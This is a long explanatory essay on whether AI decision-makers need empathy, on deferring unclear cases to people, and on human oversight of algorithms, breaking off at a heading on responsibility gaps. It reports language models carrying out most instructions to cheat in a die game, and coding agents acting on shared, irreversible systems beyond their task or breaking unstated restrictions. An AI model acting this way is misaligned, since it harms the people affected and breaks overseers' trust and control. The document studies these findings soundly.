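Many people feel that something is missing when nobody who approves a dismissal cares about the employee, and they usually call it empathy. It is unclear whether the missing thing is a feeling, or whether software would need feelings to supply it.

### Understanding, feeling and caring

Psychologists use "empathy" to mean several things. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. *Cognitive empathy* means working out what another person thinks or feels. The claims manager uses it when she infers that the handler spent March worrying about her son. *Affective empathy* means being moved by what another person feels, as when the manager's stomach tightens while the handler describes the ward. *Concern* means wanting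 the other person to be better off. According to *Tool or Companion?*, it can follow from sharing someone's feelings, understanding them, or both.

People can understand what someone feels, share the feeling, or care about the person without doing all three. A confidence trickster is good at working out what his victims feel but has no concern for them. A visitor may find a patient's pain so upsetting that he leaves the room instead of helping. A surgeon may badly want to cure a frightened child without feeling any of the child's fear.

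A language model can do at least some of the work of cognitive empathy. Given the handler's account of March, it will suggest that she was probably frightened and exhausted. But Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, state that AI has no emotional experience and no genuine motivation to relieve suffering. If they are right, the remaining question is what a decision loses without that experience and motivation.

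One way to find out whether a decision-maker needs empathy is to separate the functions empathy serves, as *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* recommends for research on the subject. In a dismissal, empathy may help the manager notice what matters to the handler, make her reluctant to do harm, and show the handler respect. A system without feelings might serve some of these functions by other means.

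### Noticing what matters

The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argued in *In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2022) that machines cannot replace human empathy in medicine. Halpern has long held that feelings direct a doctor's attention to what matters to a particular patient. A doctor who only records that a patient refuses an operation may never learn that he is afraid to leave his disabled wife alone for a week. Similarly, a manager who is worried about the handler will ask about things that aren't on any form.

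Feelings would not have helped the office's scoring program, because its table had no column for the hospital. The software could ask everyone it flags whether anything had affected their work, and a language model could read the answers. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) cites evidence that people disclose more to a chatbot, perhaps because they don't expect it to judge them. That advantage would probably disappear if the chatbot belonged to the handler's employer and could recommend her dismissal.

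There is some evidence that readers find text from language models perceptive. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had readers rate 100 pieces of advice to an imaginary friend whose relationship might be ending, half written by people and half by GPT-4. On a five-point scale, readers gave GPT-4's advice 4.08 for seeming to detect the friend's emotional state, and the human advice 3.56. Their ratings of whether the author seemed to have felt similar emotions did not reliably differ between the two. But because the friend was imaginary, nobody could check whether any author had judged his emotions correctly. Both the people and GPT-4 were also given the facts in advance, whereas the manager has to discover them.

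A worried manager will keep asking after the handler says "I'm fine". Designers can program software to follow up too, but they have to anticipate which answers need it. Language models' empathic replies also tend to follow a template, according to *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026). Noticing a problem doesn't strictly require affective empathy, but it is useful because it makes people check things nobody told them to check.

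### Moral distance and the reluctance to harm

Dismissing somebody is unpleasant, which can be useful. A manager who has to tell the handler in person that she is losing her job will be reluctant to do it without being sure of the reasons. *Moral distance* is anything that weakens this reluctance by separating people from the harm they cause, such as physical distance, a chain of colleagues or a piece of software.

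The American psychologist Stanley Milgram measured the effect of distance in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. When the man was in another room, 65 per cent of participants continued to the highest voltage. This fell to 40 per cent when he was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. In another version, someone else worked the switch while the participant did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. Later researchers have questioned how many participants believed the shocks were real, but the differences between the versions fit the idea of moral distance well.

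Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how distance affects honesty when the intermediary is a machine. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and received one cent for every spot reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report them.

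| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| They chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Participants cheated most when they didn't have to spell out the lie. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them profit without telling the machine to cheat. A director who would never write "dismiss parents who stay with sick children" might tell a program to maximise claims closed per pound of salary, which could lead to the same dismissals. The dial may exaggerate the effect because some participants probably took a setting labelled "maximize profit" as permission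 to cheat.

In a further experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and such requests were no more common in instructions for machines than in those for people. In the die game and a second game about tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game, where cheating took money from the Red Cross.

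The human agents' refusals may have had little to do with affective empathy, since the die game has no visible victim. They are better evidence for the value of a conscience, and developers can build in a partial substitute for one. When Köbis and colleagues added an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's instruction, the models cheated much less. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity worked on GPT-4, but the other three models still usually cheated. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

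If specific bans do work better than general principles, cases that no ban covers are a problem. An insurance office can forbid its software to count family leave against anyone, but it cannot list every shabby reason for a dismissal. A decent personnel officer can still refuse an order that no policy covers.

Delegating to software doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an improvement in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous when the other person had chosen to let a language model decide as when the model had been assigned at random. Delegating to a person can also create moral distance. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people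 who chose someone to share out money on their behalf tended to pick whoever gave the least away.

An office that uses software can preserve some of the manager's reluctance by having her deliver each dismissal in person. She may examine the score of 0.70 more closely if she has to defend it to the handler that afternoon.

### Bloom's case against affective empathy

Feeling for someone can also distort a decision. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that affective empathy works like a spotlight that picks out only a few people. People feel more readily for those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves, and nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one.

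Bloom used an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard an interview with a girl called Sheri, who was dying and on a waiting list for treatment. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to remain objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

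Like the children ahead of Sheri, the colleagues who took on the handler's claims and the customers who waited for their money are not in the manager's office. The manager may give the handler three more months because the boy's illness moves her, but give none to a man whose divorce affected his work just as badly. A sick child may justify more patience than a divorce, but the amount shouldn't depend on who tells the more moving story.

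Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means concern for people's welfare guided by reasoning instead of shared feeling. He also co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI*, which points out that AI can simulate empathy without the biases that affect people. A program also does not tire after hearing many sad stories. But language models can acquire biases from the human writing they learn from, and irrelevant emotional details can sway their moral judgements too.

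Critics of Bloom reply that concern would fade if people never felt anything for one another. Bloom cites a review in which differences in empathy explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in aggression. This is some evidence that a lack of empathy doesn't make people much more violent, but a manager can neglect an employee without being aggressive. Bloom's alternative, rational compassion, also requires concern for others. A program gives weight to the handler's welfare only if its designers or its training led it to do so, and the office's scoring formula gives it none. Bloom's argument therefore weakens the case for requiring a decision-maker to have feelings, but it doesn't show that a machine has the concern he would require instead.

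### Kind words from a machine

The handler will also care how the firm tells her, and machines do well when judged on wording alone. Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments with 556 participants, who read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers in the first two experiments and from crisis-line volunteers in the last two.

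Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate than the human ones in all four experiments. In the third, which compared AI with the volunteers, the AI replies averaged 4.08 on a five-point scale and the volunteers' replies 3.47. The gap was 0.83 points when participants didn't know who had written each reply, and 0.38 when they did. However, only five volunteers wrote replies, and their training is in telephone calls. The participants were also rating replies to other people's troubles.

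Rubin and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with 6,282 participants in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*. Participants described their own emotional experiences and received replies written by AI, some of which the researchers labelled as human. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared emotion and care.

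In the first study the effect was modest. A randomly chosen participant who believed the author was human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen participant from the other group roughly 60 per cent of the time. Zhao (2025) repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants and found a somewhat larger effect, reported in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a course project that was not peer reviewed. The AI label clearly lowered ratings for sharing feelings and caring, but not for understanding. People therefore seem fairly willing to believe that a machine understands them, but less willing to believe that it cares.

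Festor and colleagues found much weaker signs of a penalty. In their first experiment, the average quality rating for GPT-4's advice was 4.13 when it was labelled as human-written and 3.91 when it was labelled as AI-written. The overall effect of the label did not meet their strict test of significance. Their participants were judging advice to somebody else, which may be why they cared less about its author.

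People also don't always choose the kind of reply they rate more highly. In three experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations and chose between a human reply and an AI reply for each. They chose the human reply in 57 to 62 per cent of trials, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they received. On a seven-point scale, AI replies scored over 0.8 points higher when student assistants had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 points higher when the human replies came from crisis responders and writers selected for their empathy. AI may therefore have an advantage over an ordinary person's quick reply, but hardly any over a good human reply.

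Anat Perry, a psychologist who worked on the Rubin studies, has an explanation for the preference. In *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy* (2023), she argued that human empathy is valuable partly because people have limited time and emotional energy and choose to spend some on one another. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that such effort signals closeness and future commitment, so empathy loses meaning when it takes little effort. This explanation fits poorly with Wenger's finding that participants chose human replies more often even though they thought more effort had gone into the AI replies.

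*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, objects that the value of empathy does not depend only on how the recipient sees it. A parent's care is good for a child even if the child doubts it is sincere, and therapy can help people who distrust psychologists. By the same reasoning, the handler might be better off with a fair program she dislikes than with a charming manager who has favourites.

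Perry's theory applies unusually to a dismissal, because the firm is ending its relationship with the handler and its sympathy can't lead to much for her beyond a good reference. Her colleagues may learn more from it, because how the firm treats her suggests how it would treat them. The experiments also differ from a dismissal in that the source of the sympathy hadn't caused the trouble. A warm letter from the firm that is dismissing her might annoy the handler, whoever wrote it. She would probably get more from half an hour with a manager who listened and could still change the decision, even if the manager expressed herself badly.

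### How people judge algorithmic decisions

Min Kyung Lee, in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), described decisions at work and told participants that either a manager or an algorithm had made them. Participants considered the two equally fair when the decision was about assigning or scheduling work. They considered the algorithm less fair, and trusted it less, when the decision was about hiring or evaluating people. Some found evaluation by a machine dehumanising.

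In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war. Participants objected to machines making moral decisions partly because they believed machines could not fully think or feel. They objected even when the decision turned out well, but less when the machine only gave advice.

David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon found a different reason in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020). Across five experiments with about 2,450 people, participants thought a staffing decision was less fair when an algorithm made it, because they assumed the algorithm had left out context and anything hard to measure. That assumption is true of the office's scoring formula but would be less true of a language model that had read the handler's file and her answers. Giving the system better information might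 therefore satisfy these participants, but would not satisfy people who object because a machine has no feelings.

All three publications appeared before ChatGPT made language models familiar, so attitudes may have changed. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that people's aversion to algorithms can weaken with experience and successful use. In any case, a decision can seem fair when it isn't. For example, employers have always been able to make a bad dismissal sound considerate.

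### From "it cannot feel" to "it must not decide"

Many people move quickly from a machine's lack of feeling to a ban on its making decisions. Written out, the argument is short:

1. Current AI systems cannot feel anything for the people their decisions affect.
2. Anyone who cannot feel for the people affected is unfit to make decisions about them.
3. So current AI systems must not make decisions about people.

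Suppose a human manager has almost no affective empathy. He asks every struggling employee the same careful questions, checks the answers, refuses to dismiss anyone without a good reason and breaks bad news politely in person. Few firms would bar him from the job, and some employees would prefer him to a warmer manager who plays favourites. If he is fit to decide, premise 2 is false.

Still, this manager makes up for his lack of feeling in ways that current software only partly can. He wants to treat people properly, so he looks for facts that his questions missed and refuses indecent orders that no rule mentions. He also gives the handler his time and attention, which are part of what people seem to value in a human reply. For dismissals, the argument therefore supports a more limited conclusion than a ban. Somebody with time to listen and the power to change the result should hear the handler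 and tell her the decision, much as laws on human review intend. Software can still analyse her figures or suggest questions to ask. A manager who copies out the score without listening to the handler doesn't meet the requirement either, even if she is capable of feeling.

Driving gives the argument less support. A driver constantly needs something like cognitive empathy, because a boy chasing a ball isn't thinking about cars and a woman looking at her phone may not have seen the one coming. Software can predict what they will do without sharing their feelings, although it sometimes predicts wrongly. In place of a human driver's reluctance to hurt people, the software gives weight to avoiding a collision, and that weight doesn't shrink when the car is running late. Anger and panic also make many people drive worse. Respect on the road is mostly conduct, such as waiting for an old man to finish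 crossing, which helps him whether or not the driver wishes him well.

Feeling might have helped in the Cruise crash of 2023, since a human driver horrified at having hit a woman would probably not have pulled over before finding her. But better sensing and a rule against moving after hitting a person could also have kept the car from pulling over. An injured pedestrian also needs someone to stay with her until the ambulance comes, and an empty car has no one who can. Robotaxi companies therefore have good reason to get a person to the scene quickly, but this need is a weak argument for requiring a human at the wheel on every trip.

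## Noticing an unclear case and passing it to a person

Managers don't have time for a long talk with every employee, and robotaxi companies can't afford to have someone watch every car. The usual way to handle a machine's limits is therefore *deferral*, in which the system decides ordinary cases and passes the others to a person. In the insurance office, the program would set most of the month's scores and send the manager the file of the claims handler whose son was in hospital.

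Passing an unclear case to a person helps only if four steps succeed. The system has to notice that the case is unclear and ask a question that would help settle it. The question has to reach a person in time, and that person has to answer better than the system would have alone. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, all four would succeed only about two times in three.

### When asking is worth the cost

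A system that asked about everything would save nobody any work. Engineers therefore weigh the burden of asking against the mistakes it prevents. A system should defer to a person when the expected harm from its own errors is greater than the expected harm from the person's errors plus the burden of asking.

Suppose the office's program is wrong for 10 per cent of handlers with low scores, and the manager is wrong for 5 per cent. A mistake costs £100, and asking the manager costs £2.

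program decides: 0.10 × 100 = 10

manager decides: 0.05 × 100 + 2 = 7

The program should ask, because that saves 3 per case on average. If a mistake cost less than 40, asking would cost more than it saved. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) defines the cost of deferring in the same form, as the expert's errors multiplied by a weight, plus a fixed fee.

In the 1950s, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out an early version of the rule for machines that read printed characters and could reject a doubtful one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule is the special case in which whoever takes over is always right. If the manager were never wrong, the only cost of deferring would be the 2 for asking, so the program should defer whenever its chance of error was above 2 per cent. If the manager is wrong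 5 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 7 per cent.

More recent systems can learn when to defer. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treated "ask the expert" as one more answer a system could give, with its own penalty, so that training could teach the system which cases the expert handles better. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), Dvijotham and colleagues tried a related method on past breast scans from Britain. It would have produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual two readers did, without missing more cancers.

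Most of the benefit comes from passing on the right cases. Suppose one file in ten is odd. The program gets 1 per cent of ordinary files and 91 per cent of odd ones wrong, while the manager gets 2 per cent of ordinary files and 32 per cent of odd ones wrong. Overall, the program's error rate is still 10 per cent and the manager's is still 5 per cent.

| Who decides | Average cost per file |
|---|---|
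| The program decides every file | 10 |
| The manager decides every file | 7 |
| The program passes on a random tenth | 9.7 |
| The program passes on the odd tenth | 4.3 |

A program that recognises the odd files and passes them to the manager does much better than the program or the manager deciding alone, although the manager still gets nearly a third of those files wrong. Passing files to the manager makes almost no difference if the program can't recognise which ones are odd.

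The rule works only if people agree on what counts as a mistake, and in dismissals they often don't. A firm may still have good reason to pass such a case to a person, because somebody should be accountable to the handler for the decision.

### How the answer can flip

If the program estimates its chance of error at 4 per cent when it is really 10, it will compare 4 with 7 and decide alone. This overconfidence is hard to avoid in an unspecified case, because a program estimates its chance of error from earlier cases that look similar, and there may be none, or they may be misleading.

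Waiting for an answer adds to the harm from asking. Suppose a stopped car causes 0.5 of harm for every minute it blocks a lane. After six minutes, the harm from asking has risen from 2 to 5, and deferring and deciding alone each cause a total of 10. After half an hour, deferring causes 22 and deciding alone still causes 10. A car that should ask on a normal day may therefore do less harm by deciding alone when the queue is as long as it was in the San Francisco blackout.

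The answer also changes if the person sees less than the machine. A manager who gets only the handler's score might be wrong 12 per cent of the time, so that deferring to her costs 12 + 2 = 14. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) shows that extra information can make deferring the better choice, if it reduces the expert's errors by enough to cover the cost of getting it. If a telephone call to the handler costs 1 and cuts the manager's error to 4 per cent, deferring costs 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and she should decide after all. A firm that finds its reviewers are worse than its software should therefore first check what information it gives them.

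Firms rarely know these error rates. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers a version of the problem in which a system always learns the outcome but gets an expert's answer only if it pays for one. An employer knows even less, because it doesn't learn the outcome for the people it dismisses.

### Whether AI agents notice a gap

Researchers have recently tested deferral in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They usually take a task that an agent can do, remove information it needs, and see whether it asks for that information.

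In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave six models shortened descriptions of 500 real software faults. The models generally didn't ask for clarification unless explicitly encouraged to. When the instructions required them to ask, all six fixed more faults, by up to 74 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. Only two models were good at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, with accuracies of 89 and 84 per cent.

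A year later, some models often asked questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 incomplete tasks and let agents question a simulated user who had the missing details. The table gives results for three of the models on two sets of 100 tasks. "Asked" is the share of attempts with at least one question, and "success" means that at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Asked, tool tasks | Success without and with asking | Asked, coding tasks | Success without and with asking |
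|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

Asking helped a lot on the tool tasks, though no model scored as high as it did with full instructions. On about a third of the coding tasks, agents could reliably work out the missing detail themselves, so not asking did less harm there.

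Models do ask fewer questions when interrupting the user seems more disruptive. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124, and its gain from asking fell from 25.6 points to 16.7.

How serious a mistake would be seems to have less effect. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance requests, such as deleting old branches of a code base. The versions varied in whether they named the exact target or only "the old one", and in whether a mistake would be contained or would affect a shared system where nobody could undo it. The second difference barely changed how often the agents went ahead. Depending on the agent, 56 to 68 per cent of runs hit a wrong target or did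 more than the task needed. (The paper's introduction gives the same range for only those runs in which the agent acted.) The researchers removed the usual step in which a user approves each action, so the results measure the agents' own caution, not the safety of a typical installation.

The kind of gap matters too. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models with four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing.

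| What was wrong with the instructions | Runs in which the agent asked | Success observed | Success estimated if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Restriction ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restriction missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that hasn't been told its goal can't proceed, so the omission is fairly obvious, but it can still finish the job when a restriction is missing. It did so in 77.5 per cent of those runs, each time breaking a rule it hadn't been told about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's box-moving robot has the same problem, because its instructions don't mention the vase. Ambiguity is also harder to notice than missing information, perhaps because each interpretation seems complete.

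The zero is somewhat harsh. In one of the tasks with an ambiguous restriction, the tools described forbidden files as relevant to checking the work, and a careful employee might have opened them too. The estimates in the last column also assume that an answer would have helped the agent perform as well as it did with complete instructions, but nobody replied to the agents. Still, the low rate of asking was observed, and it limits how much any answer could have helped.

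Agents asked in 26.6 per cent of incomplete runs with one harness, and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. A company therefore can't assume that a model it buys will ask as often in the company's own software as it did in someone else's test.

### Asking the right question in time

An agent may notice that something is missing and still ask a poor question about it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" in motor races without being told how quick a stop had to be. A simulated colleague answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps.

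Four leading models completed 67 to 91 per cent of the tasks when given all the information, but 1 to 39 per cent when they had to ask for what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, where it found 61 per cent of the gaps and just over half of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex found 14 per cent. The completion rates understate the models' ability to find gaps, because passing a task required finding every one. An agent with a 61 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in about 14 per cent of attempts.

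Many of the gaps appeared only once work had begun. When Trinh and colleagues stopped Opus 4.6 from inspecting the database before asking questions, it found 11 per cent of the gaps instead of 61 per cent. Similarly, a manager may not think to ask about March until she sees that the handler was at her desk for only 14 days.

An AI agent can also ask its question too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of supplying missing information at set points during a task. On one small set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 78 per cent of the time if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50 per cent if they learned it at three-tenths, and 40 per cent if they never learned it. Information about which file or data source to use stayed useful until about halfway. In 300 other sessions, agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2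 asked in 52 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 per cent of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50 per cent, too late for most questions about goals.

Instructions alone may not correct this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about everything or asked vague questions. They propose training with two rewards, one for questions whose answers make the correct result more likely and one for asking only when the request is ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues also trained a fairly small model to be better at asking for clarification, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks. That is encouraging, because a system that had only memorised which requests to query would not help with an unspecified case. It is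 unclear whether the skill would carry over from databases to personnel files.

None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may be better at asking questions. The simulated users were also easier to consult than most real colleagues, because they were always available and never tired.

### Whom robotaxis ask

Robotaxis on public roads have passed unclear cases to remote operators for years, but the companies publish little about it. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven of them about these operators. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, summarises the replies. Markey wants tighter regulation, and the inquiry was his own rather than a committee's, but it is the most detailed public account of who the operators are.

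All seven companies refused to say how often operators help. They said their cars could drive safely without remote help. Tesla's operators can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

The number of requests would be useful, but a car that rarely requests help may be either very capable or very overconfident, and a company could lower the number just by making its software less cautious. Regulators would also need to know how often the cars should have requested help and how often the operators were right.

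Waymo had about 70 operators on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If 1,000 cars each sent a question at once and each operator answered two a minute, the last car would wait about seven minutes.

Half of Waymo's operators work abroad, and the company requires them to have a local driving licence but not an American one. None of the other six companies uses operators overseas. Markey's office argues that foreign operators may not know American road rules, a reasonable concern, particularly about school buses. But the operator who gave the wrong answer about the bus in Austin was in Michigan, so using operators in the United States does not guarantee correct answers.

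The office also worries about connection delays. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its domestic operators and 250 for those overseas, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. These delays matter a great deal when someone is steering a car remotely, but much less when a stationary car is waiting for an operator's answer, because the operator needs far longer than half a second to study the scene.

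Every company said that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin car followed such advice. A car can reject an instruction to drive into a wall that it has clearly detected. Rejecting bad advice is harder when the car is unsure, and the Austin car asked about the bus because it couldn't tell which answer was right.

When remote help fails, someone nearby has to step in. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has announced a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for remote operators' location, qualifications and connection delays.

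### People who check a machine's answer

Passing a case to a person helps little if that person accepts whatever the system recommends. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output over other evidence. A person with this bias may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated the second kind in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that usually announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time. Students without the aid did so 97 per cent of the time, although both groups saw the same instrument readings.

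Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent.

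Other reviewers approve things because they are busy or because earlier checks found nothing. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its programming agent approve 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who has just approved thirty harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one closely.

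In an extreme case in Michigan, a state computer system called MiDAS accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later reviewed the accusations and found that about 85 per cent of those the system had made alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which staff had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed. Their involvement probably prevented some false accusations, but it was a poor safeguard because many still got through.

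### Green's case against relying on oversight

The American researcher Ben Green (2022) drew a broader conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 such policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments want to use algorithms that make serious mistakes or treat people unfairly.
2. Policies permit this on condition that a person oversees the algorithm.
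3. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what those policies expect of them. They accept bad recommendations and override good ones.
4. So the condition doesn't correct the algorithm's flaws, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to adopt.

Such a policy can therefore do harm even if the reviewer catches a few mistakes, because the agency might not have bought the tool without the promise of review. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would have a chance to review that evidence. The corroboration duty in California's SB 947 looks vulnerable to his criticism, since a reviewer can meet that duty with the same data that produced the score.

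Premise 3 is too sweeping if it covers every kind of review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child neglect see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

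A Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women shows that software can also direct people's attention well. Lång and colleagues (2023) had an AI system sort breast scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the comparison group, and the AI-supported group needed 44 per cent fewer readings.

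*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments and helps to explain the mixed record. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. That fits the deferral rule, under which a person should get only the cases she handles better than the AI. It also supports Green's demand for evidence, because an employer can't tell whether people or the AI will do better without testing.

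### What a useful handover needs

The reviewer needs information that the system lacked, above all the handler's own account and a way to ask her more. It also helps to state the specific doubt, such as "six absences without a recorded reason", because "low confidence" doesn't show the reviewer where to look. In Austin the car's question was specific, but the company's system let the car act on a single wrong answer. Asking a second operator, or having the car stay stopped by default while the bus's stop arms were out, would have made that mistake less dangerous.

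She also needs time, so the dismissal letter should wait until she has decided, even if a slow review costs the firm a few days' pay. A self-driving car can safely hand a decision to a remote operator only if it can wait somewhere safe for the answer. At 65 miles per hour it usually can't, so a company that relies on operators to handle freeway closures needs cars that recognise a possible closure early enough to slow down or leave the road.

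Authority means that the reviewer can stop the process without damaging her career. Ibrahim Diallo's manager and director could not stop the process. An officer whose boss measures her by files closed per hour, or makes her justify her decision only when she disagrees with the system, will soon learn to agree with it.

The skill needed to disagree with an AI can fade. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After some months of using AI, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes over those months may have contributed to the drop. But a manager who sees only the unusual files could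 plausibly lose her sense of what an ordinary bad month looks like, so it would be sensible to have her decide some ordinary cases without AI.

Firms can also design the task to make agreement less automatic. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that people followed wrong advice less often if they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. Participants liked this less, which may be why few products use it. Airports insert pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images to check that screeners are paying attention. An employer could likewise add a few files with known mistakes and count how many its reviewers catch, provided no real employee's job depended on the result.

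All these measures apply only to cases that reach a reviewer. The program may never pass on the handler's file, because nothing in its table looks doubtful. But she and her colleagues know about the hospital. If any of them can send the file to the manager before the letter takes effect, the office no longer depends entirely on the program to detect missing information. However, an employee who is frightened, or who doesn't know that software scored her, may say nothing. This approach also does little for driving, where the people who can see that a car has misread the road often have no way to intervene before it moves.

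## The responsibility gap argument and its critics

Sometimes a machine harms somebody even though everyone involved has a decent excuse. The engineer could not have predicted the failure, the company tested its system carefully, and the customer followed the instructions. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers have argued about such gaps for over twenty years, often with autonomous weapons in mind.

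### Control and knowledge

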